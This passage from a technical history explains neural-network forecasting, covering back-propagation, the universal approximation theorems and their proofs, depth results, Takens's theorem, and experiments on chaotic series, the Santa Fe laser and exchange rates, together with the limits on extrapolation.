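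The exponent matters so much because its effects build up from year to year. Werbos traced the problem to regression, which fits one-step forecasts and does not penalise errors that accumulate. He thought many economic models had the same weakness. His paper appeared two years before the forecast year, so he could not compare the predicted $7.30 with the actual price.

### Hidden units that learn features

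David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, rediscovered back-propagation in 1982. He started from Widrow and Hoff's rule and looked for a version that would work with hidden layers. *backstory of backpropagation* quotes his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who recalled telling Rumelhart that it would not work because it would get stuck in local minima. Hinton spent more than a year on another kind of network before returning to back-propagation.

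*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method famous. It presented the learning of useful features as the main advance over the perceptron, whose A-units had fixed inputs. One of its networks learned to tell whether a row of six on/off inputs was symmetrical. It used two hidden units, whose weights were equal in size and opposite in sign on the two sides of the centre, so symmetrical inputs cancelled out. On each side the weights were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no other pattern could cancel. Training used all 64 possible inputs, so the experiment shows that the network could discover a feature but does not test whether it could generalise.

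Another network learned facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it had to output the person or people who fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about the structure of the families. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, some hidden units represented a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right. Guessing among the 24 people would almost never get all four right, but four cases are too few to estimate how often the network would fail.

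Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that gradient descent might not find the best weights. They had found poor local minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections let training get around them. Their evidence came from small problems, but Terrence Sejnowski soon used back-propagation to train NETtalk, which had 18,629 weights and learned to pronounce English text.

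### Who invented back-propagation

People still dispute who invented back-propagation, partly because they use the word for different things. Linnainmaa has the strongest claim to the algorithm in its general, efficient form, although control engineers had come close. Werbos developed it independently and, in 1974, explained how to use it to fit almost any forecasting model.

Its use on neural networks is harder to date. Amari had the idea of gradient training in 1967. Werbos's 1971 proposal circulated only privately, and Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* credits Werbos with the first published application to networks, in 1982. David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently reached similar methods by 1985, and the 1986 paper credits both.

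That paper does not mention Linnainmaa or Werbos. Rumelhart later said that he had not known of Werbos's work and that perhaps the group should have searched more thoroughly for earlier research. The argument resumed after Hinton received the 2019 Honda Prize. Schmidhuber objected that Hinton had not invented back-propagation, and Hinton replied that he had never claimed to, according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020).

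Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that hidden units trained by back-propagation learn useful features. That demonstration, more than the algorithm, brought researchers back to networks with several layers. Werbos had already put the algorithm into forecasting software at MIT by 1975, but the software fitted equations that a social scientist had written down. With a network, the forecaster no longer had to choose the form of the equation in advance.

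## The universal approximation theorems

A network frees the forecaster from choosing an equation only if it can represent whatever relationship the data contain. In 1969, Minsky and Papert showed that there are many relationships a single trainable layer cannot represent. Twenty years later, three papers proved that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation.

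### A staircase of sigmoids

The idea is easiest to see with one input. The weight in the sigmoid unit σ(1000(x − 0.3)) is so large that the unit behaves almost like a switch. Its output is below 0.01 when x is less than 0.295 and above 0.99 when x is more than 0.305. Subtracting a second unit, σ(1000(x − 0.4)), leaves a bump that is about 1 between 0.3 and 0.4 and about 0 elsewhere. The output weights set the height of the bump, and a row of bumps with different heights forms a step function that can approximate a curve.

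Suppose the network's output has to stay within 0.1 of x² for x between 0 and 1. Ten steps of width 0.1 are enough if the height of each step is the average of x² at its two ends. The first step has height (0 + 0.01)/2 = 0.005 and the last has height (0.81 + 1)/2 = 0.905. The error is largest on the last step, where the curve is steepest, and reaches 0.095 at x = 1. Neighbouring steps share an edge, so the network needs only nine hidden units, one for each rise. Their output weights are 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.18, and the output bias is 0.005.

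Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, prove a general version. If a function changes by at most C for each unit of x, then C/ε threshold units, rounded up, keep the error on the interval from 0 to 1 within ε. Each step in their approximation takes the function's value at the step's left end, so x², whose slope reaches 2, needs 20 units for an error of 0.1. Using the average of the function's values at the step's two ends halves the number of units.

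The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. With steps of 0.1, two inputs require 100 cells, three require 1,000 and d require 10^d. A lookback window of 12 months would require a trillion cells, but a century of monthly data provides only 1,188 windows.

With two inputs, a simple staircase approximation also needs a second hidden layer. Each unit's step extends along a whole line, so adding a bump in x₁ to a bump in x₂ produces a cross. The sum is 2 in the cell where the bumps meet, 1 along the arms and 0 elsewhere. A unit in the second hidden layer with a threshold of 1.5 is active only in that cell. By 1988, several researchers had proved that two hidden layers are enough, but it was still unknown whether one hidden layer of ordinary sigmoid units was enough.

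### The theorems of 1989

A network with one hidden layer of n units and a linear output computes

G(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_nσ(w_n·x + b_n).

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network G with one hidden layer of sigmoidal units can approximate any continuous function f of inputs between 0 and 1. For any error ε above zero, some number n of hidden units, with suitable weights and biases, makes |G(x) − f(x)| less than ε at every point x. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same conclusion under slightly different conditions.

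| Paper | Activation function | Region | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybenko | Continuous; approaches 0 at one extreme and 1 at the other, but need not always rise | Every input between 0 and 1 | Hahn–Banach theorem |
| Funahashi | Continuous, bounded and increasing | Any closed and bounded region | Fourier transforms |
| Hornik and colleagues | Never falls; approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes, and may jump | Any closed and bounded region | Stone–Weierstrass theorem |

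All three theorems allow as many units as necessary and weights of any size. They also require a continuous target. If the target jumps from 0 to 1, a continuous network has to pass through the values in between, so its error reaches at least about 0.5 near the jump. This matters for classification, where the right answer jumps at the boundary between classes. Cybenko proved that a network can still match the labels everywhere except in a set of points whose total volume is as small as desired. Hornik and colleagues extended their theorem to practically every function that could arise in an application, if "close" means that large errors are improbable.

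Funahashi pointed out that a network of sigmoid units can only approximate some continuous functions. The network always computes a smooth function, so it cannot exactly equal a function with a corner, such as |x|.

### Cybenko's proof

Cybenko did not construct a network. The proof assumes that networks fail to come close to some continuous function, and derives a contradiction.

Adding two networks of this kind, or multiplying one by a number, gives another, just as it does for points on a plane through the origin. A plane does not fill three-dimensional space, so there is a direction perpendicular to all of it. The Hahn–Banach theorem provides the equivalent for functions. If networks cannot approximate every continuous function, there is a measurement that gives zero for every network but not for every continuous function. A theorem by Frigyes Riesz shows that this measurement consists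 of multiplying the function's value at each point by a fixed positive or negative "charge" spread over the region, then adding up the results.

A single unit is also a network, so its total is zero for any weights and bias. As the weights grow, the sigmoid approaches a step, which is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The total for a step is the charge on the side where it is 1, so the charge on each side of any flat boundary is zero.

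With one input, this almost finishes the proof. If the charge to the right of 0.3 and the charge to the right of 0.4 are both zero, then so is the charge between them. The same holds for every interval, however short, so there is no charge anywhere. With several inputs, parallel cuts only produce slabs, and positive and negative charge could cancel inside a slab. But sums of slabs of different heights can approximate any wave that runs in the same direction as closely as needed, so the total is zero for every sine and cosine wave in every direction. This is only possible if the charge is zero everywhere. The measurement would then give zero for every continuous function, which contradicts the assumption.

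The other two proofs are closer to the staircase argument. Hornik and colleagues used the fact that sums and products of cosines can approximate any continuous function. A product of two cosines equals a sum of two others, so sums can replace the products. Each remaining cosine depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, so a staircase of units can approximate it, and one hidden layer is enough. Funahashi also broke the target into waves, using bumps made from two shifted sigmoids, and replaced the resulting integral with a finite sum of units.

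### Kolmogorov's exact representation

Supporters of neural networks had earlier cited a theorem that the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1957. Any continuous function of d inputs between 0 and 1 can be written exactly as

f(x) = Σ_q ψ_q(φ_{q,1}(x₁) + φ_{q,2}(x₂) + … + φ_{q,d}(x_d)), with q running from 1 to 2d + 1,

where every φ and ψ is a continuous function of one variable. For two inputs, the formula has ten inner functions and five outer ones, however complicated f is. In 1987, Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that it has the form of a network with two hidden layers.

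The outer functions depend on f, so a designer would need new activation functions for every task and would have to know f already to choose them. The inner functions are the same for every f, but Mukherjee and Talukdar note that they are not smooth in general. Hornik and colleagues objected that the theorem could not explain the success of practical networks, which use one standard activation function and add units until the error is small enough. Their own theorem covers such networks, but it provides neither exact equality nor a fixed number of units.

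The number of units therefore means little unless the activation function is restricted. According to Ismailov's *Universal approximation theorem for neural networks* (2024), networks with certain computable activation functions need only a very small number of hidden units to approximate any continuous function. These functions are specially constructed, so the complexity moves from the network into its activation function. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a recent design, train the one-variable functions themselves. Mukherjee and Talukdar consider it an open question whether these networks are more efficient than ordinary ones.

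### Which activation functions work

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation function gives universal approximation, and attributed this property to the architecture. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1992), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with a Non-Polynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then proved that a continuous activation function gives universal approximation if and only if it is not a polynomial. Their theorem also covers some activation functions with jumps.

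Polynomial activation functions fail because adding polynomials never raises their degree. If every hidden unit squares its weighted sum, a network with one hidden layer computes a quadratic function of its inputs, however many units it has. Its error in approximating x³ reaches at least 0.25 somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1.

Other smooth activation functions work because differences between units produce powers of the input. For a small number h,

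[σ(b + hx) + σ(b − hx) − 2σ(b)] / h² ≈ σ″(b)·x²,

where σ″ is the second derivative. Dividing by σ″(b) leaves x². Differences between more units give x³, x⁴ and so on. If σ is not a polynomial, every power has some bias b for which the derivative it needs is not zero. The network can therefore build any polynomial, and Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. Leshno and colleagues extended the argument to several inputs and to activation functions that are not smooth.

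With b = 1 and h = 0.1, the formula approximates x² to within 0.0012 everywhere between 0 and 1. It needs only two sigmoid units, while the staircase used nine for an error of 0.095. However, the two-unit network is very sensitive to small errors. Both output weights are about −1,101 and the output bias is about 1,609, so the answer is a small difference between large numbers. An error of 0.001 in one hidden unit's output would change the result by 1.1.

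The bias is essential too. Without it, units with a sine activation compute only functions of the form sin(wx), which change sign when x does. No sum of them can approximate cos x between −1 and 1, because cos x has the same value at x and −x. With a bias, a single unit is enough, since sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

Hornik's 1991 theorem does not cover the ReLU, which is unbounded, but the 1992 theorem of Leshno and colleagues does, because the ReLU is not a polynomial. The 1989 theorem of Hornik and colleagues covers it indirectly, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1.

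### How many units a network needs

Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality. The statistician Andrew Barron then found a large class of functions for which the required accuracy does not depend on the number of inputs in this way. The class in Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, consists of functions made of waves without too much high-frequency content. To measure this, Barron multiplied the strength of each wave by its frequency and added up the results:

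C = ∫ |w| |f̃(w)| dw,

where f̃(w) is the strength of the wave with frequency w. If C is finite, then for every n there is a network with n sigmoid units whose mean squared error, over a ball of radius r, is at most

(2rC)² / n.

For example, the wave cos(5x) has C = 5, so with r = 1 the bound is 100/n, and 10,000 units guarantee a mean squared error of at most 0.01. With one input, far fewer units would achieve this. Doubling the number of units halves the bound, whatever the number of inputs.

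Methods that choose their building blocks in advance and fit only the coefficients, such as polynomials of a fixed degree, cannot match this rate. Barron proved that for the same class of functions, the squared error of any such method with n terms cannot fall faster than (1/n)^(2/d) in the worst case. With d = 20 inputs, the exponent is 0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,024 times as many terms. A network does better because training also adjusts the weights inside its units, which adapts the building blocks to the target.

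Barron's result does not remove the curse of dimensionality, because C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Barron listed many functions for which C grows only in proportion to d or √d, but a forecaster does not know the true function and so cannot calculate its C.

*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that classical smoothness-based bounds on network size cannot separate functions that are simple to describe from complicated ones. It instead estimates the size from the complexity of the target function, and predicts that simple functions need smaller networks.

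### Depth saves units

Funahashi had asked in 1989 whether more hidden layers could reach the same accuracy with fewer units. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave a simple example in which they do. The function

f(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½))

uses three units. Between 0 and 1 it rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0, like a tent. If its output becomes the input of a second copy, the result has two peaks, because the first copy runs through all the values between 0 and 1 twice, once going up and once going down. A third copy gives four peaks, and ten copies give 512.

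The ten copies use 30 units in 20 layers. The curve has 1,023 bends between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units gets only one bend from each unit, so it would need at least 1,023 units. The ten copies need far fewer because extra layers multiply the number of bends.

A shallow network cannot closely approximate this function unless it is very wide. Telgarsky took 2^k evenly spaced points and labelled them alternately 0 and 1. The network of k folds labels all of them correctly, but a two-layer network gets at least a sixth of them wrong unless it has more than 2^((k−3)/2 − 1) units per layer. For k = 43, the deep network has 129 units, while the two-layer network needs more than 524,288 per layer to get fewer than a sixth wrong. A recurrent network can label every point correctly by applying the same three units k times.

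One objection is that few real relationships alternate this fast. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a gentler example, a function that depends roughly on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can compute the squared distance in the first and apply a one-variable function to it in the second. The number of units it needs grows as a power of the number of inputs, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many. *Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?* (2016) showed that depth saves units for a large class of functions.

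Depth can also replace width. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar, the smallest width that lets a ReLU network with d inputs and one output approximate any continuous function is d + 1 units per layer, if the network can have as many layers as it needs.

### What the theorems leave open

Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that any failure of a network in practice must come from "inadequate learning, insufficient numbers of hidden units" or a relationship between inputs and target that is not deterministic. This is correct about what networks can represent, but the first two causes are so broad that no failure could count as evidence against using networks. They also argued that the theorem shows the successes of networks were not flukes. That goes too far, because polynomials are also universal approximators and often forecast badly.

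Training may fail to find good weights even when they exist. Two hidden units can compute XOR, for example, but back-propagation sometimes got stuck before reaching the solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a universal approximation theorem "is not a training theorem", since it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights or that finding them is computationally feasible. Barron proved that one can build a sufficiently accurate network by optimising one unit at a time, but knew of no algorithm that provably does this in a reasonable time when there are many inputs. Over thirty years later, *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) describes most approximation results as existence guarantees that offer little help with constructing or training the network.

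A good fit to the training data doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data either. Hornik and colleagues proved that n hidden units can match any n distinct data points exactly. The shop in the first section had four training examples, so four hidden units could fit them perfectly, even if the target values were random numbers.

Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, took the limited data into account. For N independent examples, the expected squared error on new data is at most a constant times

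C²/n + (nd/N) log N.

The first term falls as the network gets more units, because a larger network can come closer to the target. The second rises, because the same data have to determine more weights. With the best choice of n, the bound is proportional to C√((d/N) log N). For 12 inputs, the square root is about 0.69 with 120 examples and 0.10 with 12,000, so a hundred times as much data reduces the bound only by a factor of about seven. Overlapping windows of a time series would usually do worse.

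The third cause that Hornik and colleagues listed, a relationship that is not deterministic, is normal in forecasting. However, a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows that in some systems past values can determine the next one.

Their list leaves out inputs outside the region. The staircase and the two-unit network above both stay within 0.1 of x² between 0 and 1. At x = 2, where the right answer is 4, the staircase gives 0.905 and the two-unit network gives 3.98. At x = 100, even the two-unit network gives only about 509 instead of 10,000. Any network of sigmoid units eventually levels off because its units do. A forecaster has the same problem when sales grow beyond the levels in the training period.

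## The argument from universal approximation to forecasting

Forecasters used the theorems of 1989 to justify neural networks, but a theorem about approximating functions applies to forecasting only if the future is a function of the past. Takens had proved in 1981 that it is for many deterministic systems. Wan (1994), in *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines*, joined the two results. By Takens's theorem, a wide class of deterministic systems obeys an exact rule

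y_t = g(y_{t−1}, y_{t−2}, …, y_{t−T}),

where T is the length of the window. By universal approximation, a feed-forward network can approximate g. Wan called this the "basic motivation" for forecasting with neural networks.

A good forecast also requires training to find a suitable network, and the future to resemble the past. The full argument therefore has four steps:

1. The next value of a deterministic system is a function of a finite window of past values.
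2. A feed-forward network can approximate that function.
3. Training finds the approximation.
4. The future stays in the region seen in training.

The 1989 theorems show that a network can approximate g if g is continuous and the region is bounded. The rest of the argument for forecasting depends on the series.

### Takens's theorem

The state of a deterministic system is the set of numbers that determines its future. A forecaster often measures only one of them. For example, the position of a swinging pendulum does not determine its next position, because the pendulum may be moving left or right. Two successive positions give its direction and speed, so together they determine the next position.

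The same trick works for a hidden variable in a system devised by the astronomer Michel Hénon:

x_{t+1} = 1 − 1.4x_t² + z_t and z_{t+1} = 0.3x_t.

Someone who can measure only x does not know z_t. But z_t equals 0.3x_{t−1}, so

x_{t+1} = 1 − 1.4x_t² + 0.3x_{t−1}.

The previous value of x replaces the hidden variable, and a window of two values determines the next one exactly.

Takens proved that past values can generally replace hidden variables. His theorem applies to a system that settles into a bounded set of states, called its attractor. If the attractor has dimension d, then for almost any smooth measurement, a window of more than 2d evenly spaced values matches exactly one state on it. That state determines the next state, which determines the next measurement, so the next measurement is a function of the window. Shorter windows often work too. Later mathematicians extended the result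 to the fractal attractors of chaotic systems, whose dimension need not be a whole number.

The theorem assumes that the system's rule never changes and that the measurements contain no noise. It does not give a formula for g or the best spacing between the values. The curse of dimensionality can be a problem even when the window is short. For a system with d = 10, a window of 21 values is enough, but learning g requires examples from all over a ten-dimensional attractor.

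### Lapedes and Farber's chaotic series

Alan Lapedes and Robert Farber of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried the idea in 1987, two years before the approximation theorems appeared. In *Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks*, they added hidden units to Widrow and Hoff's linear predictor and trained the network by back-propagation. They tested it on chaotic series, which follow an exact rule but look random because small differences between states grow quickly.

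Their simpler series came from the logistic map,

x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 − x_t),

which produces values between 0 and 1. The network had one input, five hidden units and a linear output unit, and the input also fed the output directly. Lapedes and Farber trained it on 1,000 pairs of successive values and tested it on 500 further one-step forecasts. The root mean squared error was 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ of the data's standard deviation. They printed the trained network as a formula:

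x_{t+1} = −0.64g(−1.11x − 0.26) − 1.3g(2.22x − 1.71) − 2.285g(3.91x + 4.82) − 3.905g(2.46x − 3.05) + 5.99g(1.68x + 0.60) + 0.31x − 2.04,

where x is the present value and g(z) = ½(1 + tanh z), a sigmoid. At x = 0, 0.5 and 1 the formula gives −0.010, 0.996 and 0.001, and the right answers are 0, 1 and 0. These errors are larger than the reported one, presumably because the printed weights are rounded. The network had recovered the parabola from numbers that looked random.

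The harder test used an equation that Michael Mackey and Leon Glass had published in 1977 in work on physiological control systems:

dx/dt = 0.2x(t − τ) / (1 + x(t − τ)¹⁰) − 0.1x(t).

The rate of change depends on the value τ time units ago. The attractor's dimension is about 2.1 when τ = 17 and about 3.5 when τ = 30. For τ = 17, Takens's theorem guarantees that five past values are enough. Lapedes and Farber used the four values x(t), x(t − 6), x(t − 12) and x(t − 18), and 20 hidden units in two layers. They trained on about 500 points.

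They compared two ways of forecasting far ahead. In the direct method, they trained a separate network for each horizon. In the iterated method, they trained one network to forecast six steps ahead and fed its forecasts back as inputs to reach 12 steps, 18 steps and so on. Iteration compounds errors, but it was more accurate at long horizons, because the function for a short step is much simpler. In the logistic map, the function that gives the next value from the present one has one hump. The function for two steps ahead has two humps, and the function for ten steps ahead has 512. A network trained on 1,000 pairs to forecast ten steps ahead directly would have about two pairs per hump.

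Lapedes and Farber reported that the iterated network was "orders of magnitude" more accurate at long horizons than a linear predictor or a polynomial of degree six. The linear predictor also needed 2,000 training points to reach reasonable accuracy. A polynomial of degree six with four inputs has 210 coefficients, roughly as many as the network had weights, so the comparison was fair in size. The polynomial became highly unstable when iterated because its high powers magnify errors.

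Their Los Alamos colleagues Doyne Farmer and John Sidorowich matched the network's accuracy approximately by fitting a separate linear model to each neighbourhood of similar windows. Their method used 10,000 to 20,000 points but ran in a few minutes on a Cray supercomputer, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for the network. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence for nonlinear models on chaotic data, and weaker evidence for networks in particular.

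These series also met all of the argument's conditions by construction, because a known equation generated them, they contained no noise, and they never left the region of the training data. Lapedes and Farber listed noisy data and poor local minima among the issues they had not addressed. In *How Neural Nets Work*, they added that good minima seemed common in practice but were "never guaranteed".

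### The Santa Fe laser

Gershenfeld and Weigend (1993) describe a forecasting competition run through the Santa Fe Institute. New methods such as neural networks were giving results that were unreliable and hard to compare with those of established methods, so the organisers gave all entrants the same data. One series consisted of 1,000 measurements of the intensity of an infrared laser, and entrants had to forecast the next 100 without knowing what the series was. The intensity oscillates with growing swings until it suddenly collapses, and then the swings grow again.

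Wan won with a feed-forward network in which each connection was an adaptive filter with several weights instead of one. It had two hidden layers of 12 units, and each forecast depended on the previous 33 values. The network had 1,080 filter weights and 25 biases, a total of 1,105 parameters for 1,000 data points. Wan acknowledged that a statistician would probably object to having more parameters than data points.

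Wan used the first 900 points for training and the last 100 to choose between networks. Larger networks always had smaller one-step errors, even on the last 100 points, but they often gave worse iterated forecasts, so Wan chose between them by iterated error. The table gives the mean squared error divided by the variance of the series, so always forecasting the average would score 1.

| Points | One-step forecasts | Iterated forecasts |
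|---|---|---|
| 100–1000 (mostly training data) | 0.00044 | – |
| 900–1000 | 0.00070 | 0.0026 |
| 1001–1050 | 0.00061 | 0.0061 |
| 1001–1100 | 0.0230 | 0.0551 |
| 1001–1100, as submitted | – | 0.0273 |

The one-step error over all 100 test points is about 38 times the error over the first 50, because the laser collapsed in the second half. The iterated forecast predicted the collapse but became less accurate soon afterwards. Wan therefore submitted the first 75 forecast values and copied the last 25 from a similar stretch of the training data, which halved the error.

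The organisers later released 10,000 more points. Wan ran the same network from four other starting points in the series and got errors of 0.023, 0.065, 0.16 and 0.487, so the winning score was near the good end of a wide range. Wan also retrained the network from new starting weights, and three of the four attempts gave equivalent forecasts, so training can find a good approximation but does not always do so.

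The training data contained only two collapses. In *Does a Meeting in Santa Fe Imply Chaos?*, Smith (1993) argued that two were too few to show that the statistics of the series were stable, or that the laser was chaotic. The sensor also reached its maximum reading of 255 just when collapses tended to occur, which hid details that might have predicted them. Simple methods that looked up similar windows forecast the series well until the collapse, as did entrants who matched the patterns by eye, so the contest depended largely on that one event.

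Wan also briefly tried the competition's computer-generated chaotic series. It had 100,000 points and should have suited the argument well, but the results were "not encouraging". Wan blamed a lack of time and resources and thought more testing was necessary. The series was high-dimensional, which makes g harder to learn.

Networks did not win every contest of this kind. *The K.U. Leuven Competition Data* (Suykens and Vandewalle, 2000) describes a 1998 contest in which entrants received 2,000 points from a simulated electronic circuit and forecast the next 200. James McNames won against 16 other entries with a method that bases its forecasts on the past stretches of the series most similar to the latest one.

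### Sunspots and exchange rates

Measured series are often short and noisy, so a flexible network can easily overfit them. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, dealt with this by adding a penalty to the training error. Training minimises

Σ (error)² + c Σ (w²/w₀²) / (1 + w²/w₀²),

where the second sum runs over all the weights w, and c and w₀ are constants. If w₀ = 1, a weight of 0.1 costs 0.01c, a weight of 3 costs 0.9c and a weight of 10 costs 0.99c. The penalty therefore roughly counts the large weights, and training shrinks any weight that does too little to reduce the error. The constant c starts at zero, so that the network can use all its weights at first. It rises slowly while training goes well and falls if the error grows.

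Their network for yearly sunspot numbers used the previous 12 values and ended up with three hidden units. Its errors on new data were half those of a benchmark model by the statistician Howell Tong. Using four times as many past values did not make the forecasts worse, because the network ignored the irrelevant ones. In *Predicting the Future*, a longer paper on sunspots, the group also used validation, checking the error on data kept out of training.

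Exchange rates were much harder to forecast. The network used information up to a Monday to forecast the next day's percentage change in the dollar price of the German mark. It had 61 inputs, including 45 past daily changes, five hidden units, and two outputs, one for the size of the change and one for its direction. This gave it 322 adjustable numbers for 501 training examples. Without precautions against overfitting, forecasts on new data were "hopeless" almost from the start of training. With the penalty, the network explained between 2.5% and 4% of the variance in two test periods of 87 and 128 days. Adding large random errors to the inputs during training worked about as well.

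The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.21 with the actual changes. Over 128 days, chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The paper covers only one of the 25 combinations of five currencies and five weekdays. However, the result is more credible because the network had no forecasting ability when Weigend and colleagues shuffled the series or reversed it in time.

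The penalty left only one or two hidden units, and their inputs stayed in the range where a sigmoid is almost a straight line. Weigend and colleagues therefore tried a linear network with the same penalty, and it did about as well. For this series, the ability to approximate any continuous function made little difference.

### Noise and the conditional mean

Exchange rates do not follow an exact rule that a forecaster can recover from past prices. The same window can lead to different next values, so no function g fits them all. Wan worked out what a network should learn in that case. If N is the network's forecast and μ is the conditional mean, the average of all the values that could follow the window, then

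E[(y − N)²] = E[(y − μ)²] + E[(N − μ)²],

where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. The network has no influence on the first term on the right. The best it can do is to make the second term zero by forecasting μ. For example, if sales of 8 and 16 are equally likely to follow a certain window, the best forecast is 12 and its mean squared error is 16, even though sales never equal 12.

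The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. It no longer depends on Takens's theorem, because μ is a function of the window whether or not the system is deterministic, and a network can approximate it if it is continuous. But if μ is close to a weighted sum of past values, a linear autoregression can approximate it well with far fewer weights than a network. The exchange-rate result is an example, and business series, usually short and noisy, can cause the same difficulty. Wan also warned that the equation motivates training on squared errors but does not prove that training will reach the optimum.

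Noise also weakens the case for iterated forecasts. Suppose the next value of a series will be 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and the series follows the logistic map from then on. The best forecast of the next value is 0.5. Feeding 0.5 back into the map gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 for the step after, but 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. A network trained directly on two-step forecasts would learn to predict 0.84. Lapedes and Farber's result in favour of iteration came from noise-free data, where this problem does not arise.

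### How far ahead chaos allows

Even a perfect model cannot forecast a chaotic system indefinitely, because nobody can measure its present state exactly. A small initial error e₀ grows on average to about e₀·e^{λt} after time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. An error that starts at e₀ reaches size E after

t = (1/λ) ln(E/e₀).

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time errors take to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In the logistic map λ = ln 2, so errors double at every step. Lapedes and Farber's one-step error of 0.00014 standard deviations would reach one standard deviation after about 13 steps. A network ten times as accurate would take only three or four steps longer to reach that error.

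This limit applies to every forecasting method, as Lapedes and Farber pointed out, so it is no reason to prefer another method to a network. Better models can still get closer to the limit. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) compared 24 methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems. One of the best was N-BEATS, a deep feed-forward network from 2019, which stayed in phase with the Mackey–Glass series for about 22 Lyapunov times. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) uses N-BEATS as a baseline in a test lasting about ten Lyapunov times.

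Such horizons depend on nearly exact data, because an average error grows by a factor of about 3.6 billion over 22 Lyapunov times. The Santa Fe laser's sensor recorded whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a single reading was accurate to about one part in 255. If the laser is chaotic, an error of that size would grow to the full range in about 5.5 Lyapunov times, although combining several readings can reduce the initial error. In an earlier benchmark, *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling* (2021), N-BEATS also did best when the data contained noise. The benchmark confirmed on a large scale that systems with larger Lyapunov exponents are harder to forecast.

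### Outside the training region

The logistic map never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, but a series with a trend leaves the training region, where networks of sigmoid units level off. Suppose that sales rise by 1 every month and the training data cover values from 10 to 20. The right rule is ŷ_t = y_{t−1} + 1. A network with a single sigmoid unit can match it closely:

ŷ_t = 40σ((y_{t−1} − 15)/10) − 4.

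| Last value | Right forecast | Network's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 16 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 21 | 20.9 |
| 30 | 31 | 28.7 |
| 50 | 51 | 34.8 |

The network's error is at most about 0.1 in the training region, but its output can never exceed 36. Its iterated forecasts do even worse. Starting from 20, they rise more and more slowly and level off at about 26, where the forecast equals the input, while the linear rule continues the trend forever.

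Lapedes and Farber saw the same flattening in 1987. One of their networks learned to square the rate of change of a signal, and its output formed a parabola near the training data but levelled off further out. They considered the flat part irrelevant because the inputs would not fall in that range. They also wrote that the idea of training fails unless the training data are typical of later data.

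Sigmoids do have one advantage here, which is that they limit the output. Wan noted that this keeps iterated forecasts from growing without bound, the way Lapedes and Farber's polynomial forecasts did.

ReLU units do not level off. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on several functions and found that outside the training range their outputs quickly become linear along any line from the origin. A straight line fitted to the outputs there explained more than 99% of their variance, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They proved that the outputs become linear for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained in very small steps, and found the same pattern in experiments with other widths and depths.

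A straight-line continuation is exactly right for some trends, including the rule ŷ_t = y_{t−1} + 1. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error was much larger when some inputs were always positive or never changed. Covering every direction is difficult in forecasting. Sales, for example, are never negative, so windows of raw sales cover only some directions. Subtracting the average helps, but neighbouring values are usually similar, so the windows still lie in a narrow band.

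In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) compared activation functions by training networks to fit x² between −3 and 3 and testing them up to ±6. Outside the training range, the ReLU network continued in nearly straight lines. A line that continues the curve's slope at x = 3 reaches 27 at x = 6, where x² is 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, smooth relatives of the ReLU that many current models use, did best within the tested range, but a similar one gave about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

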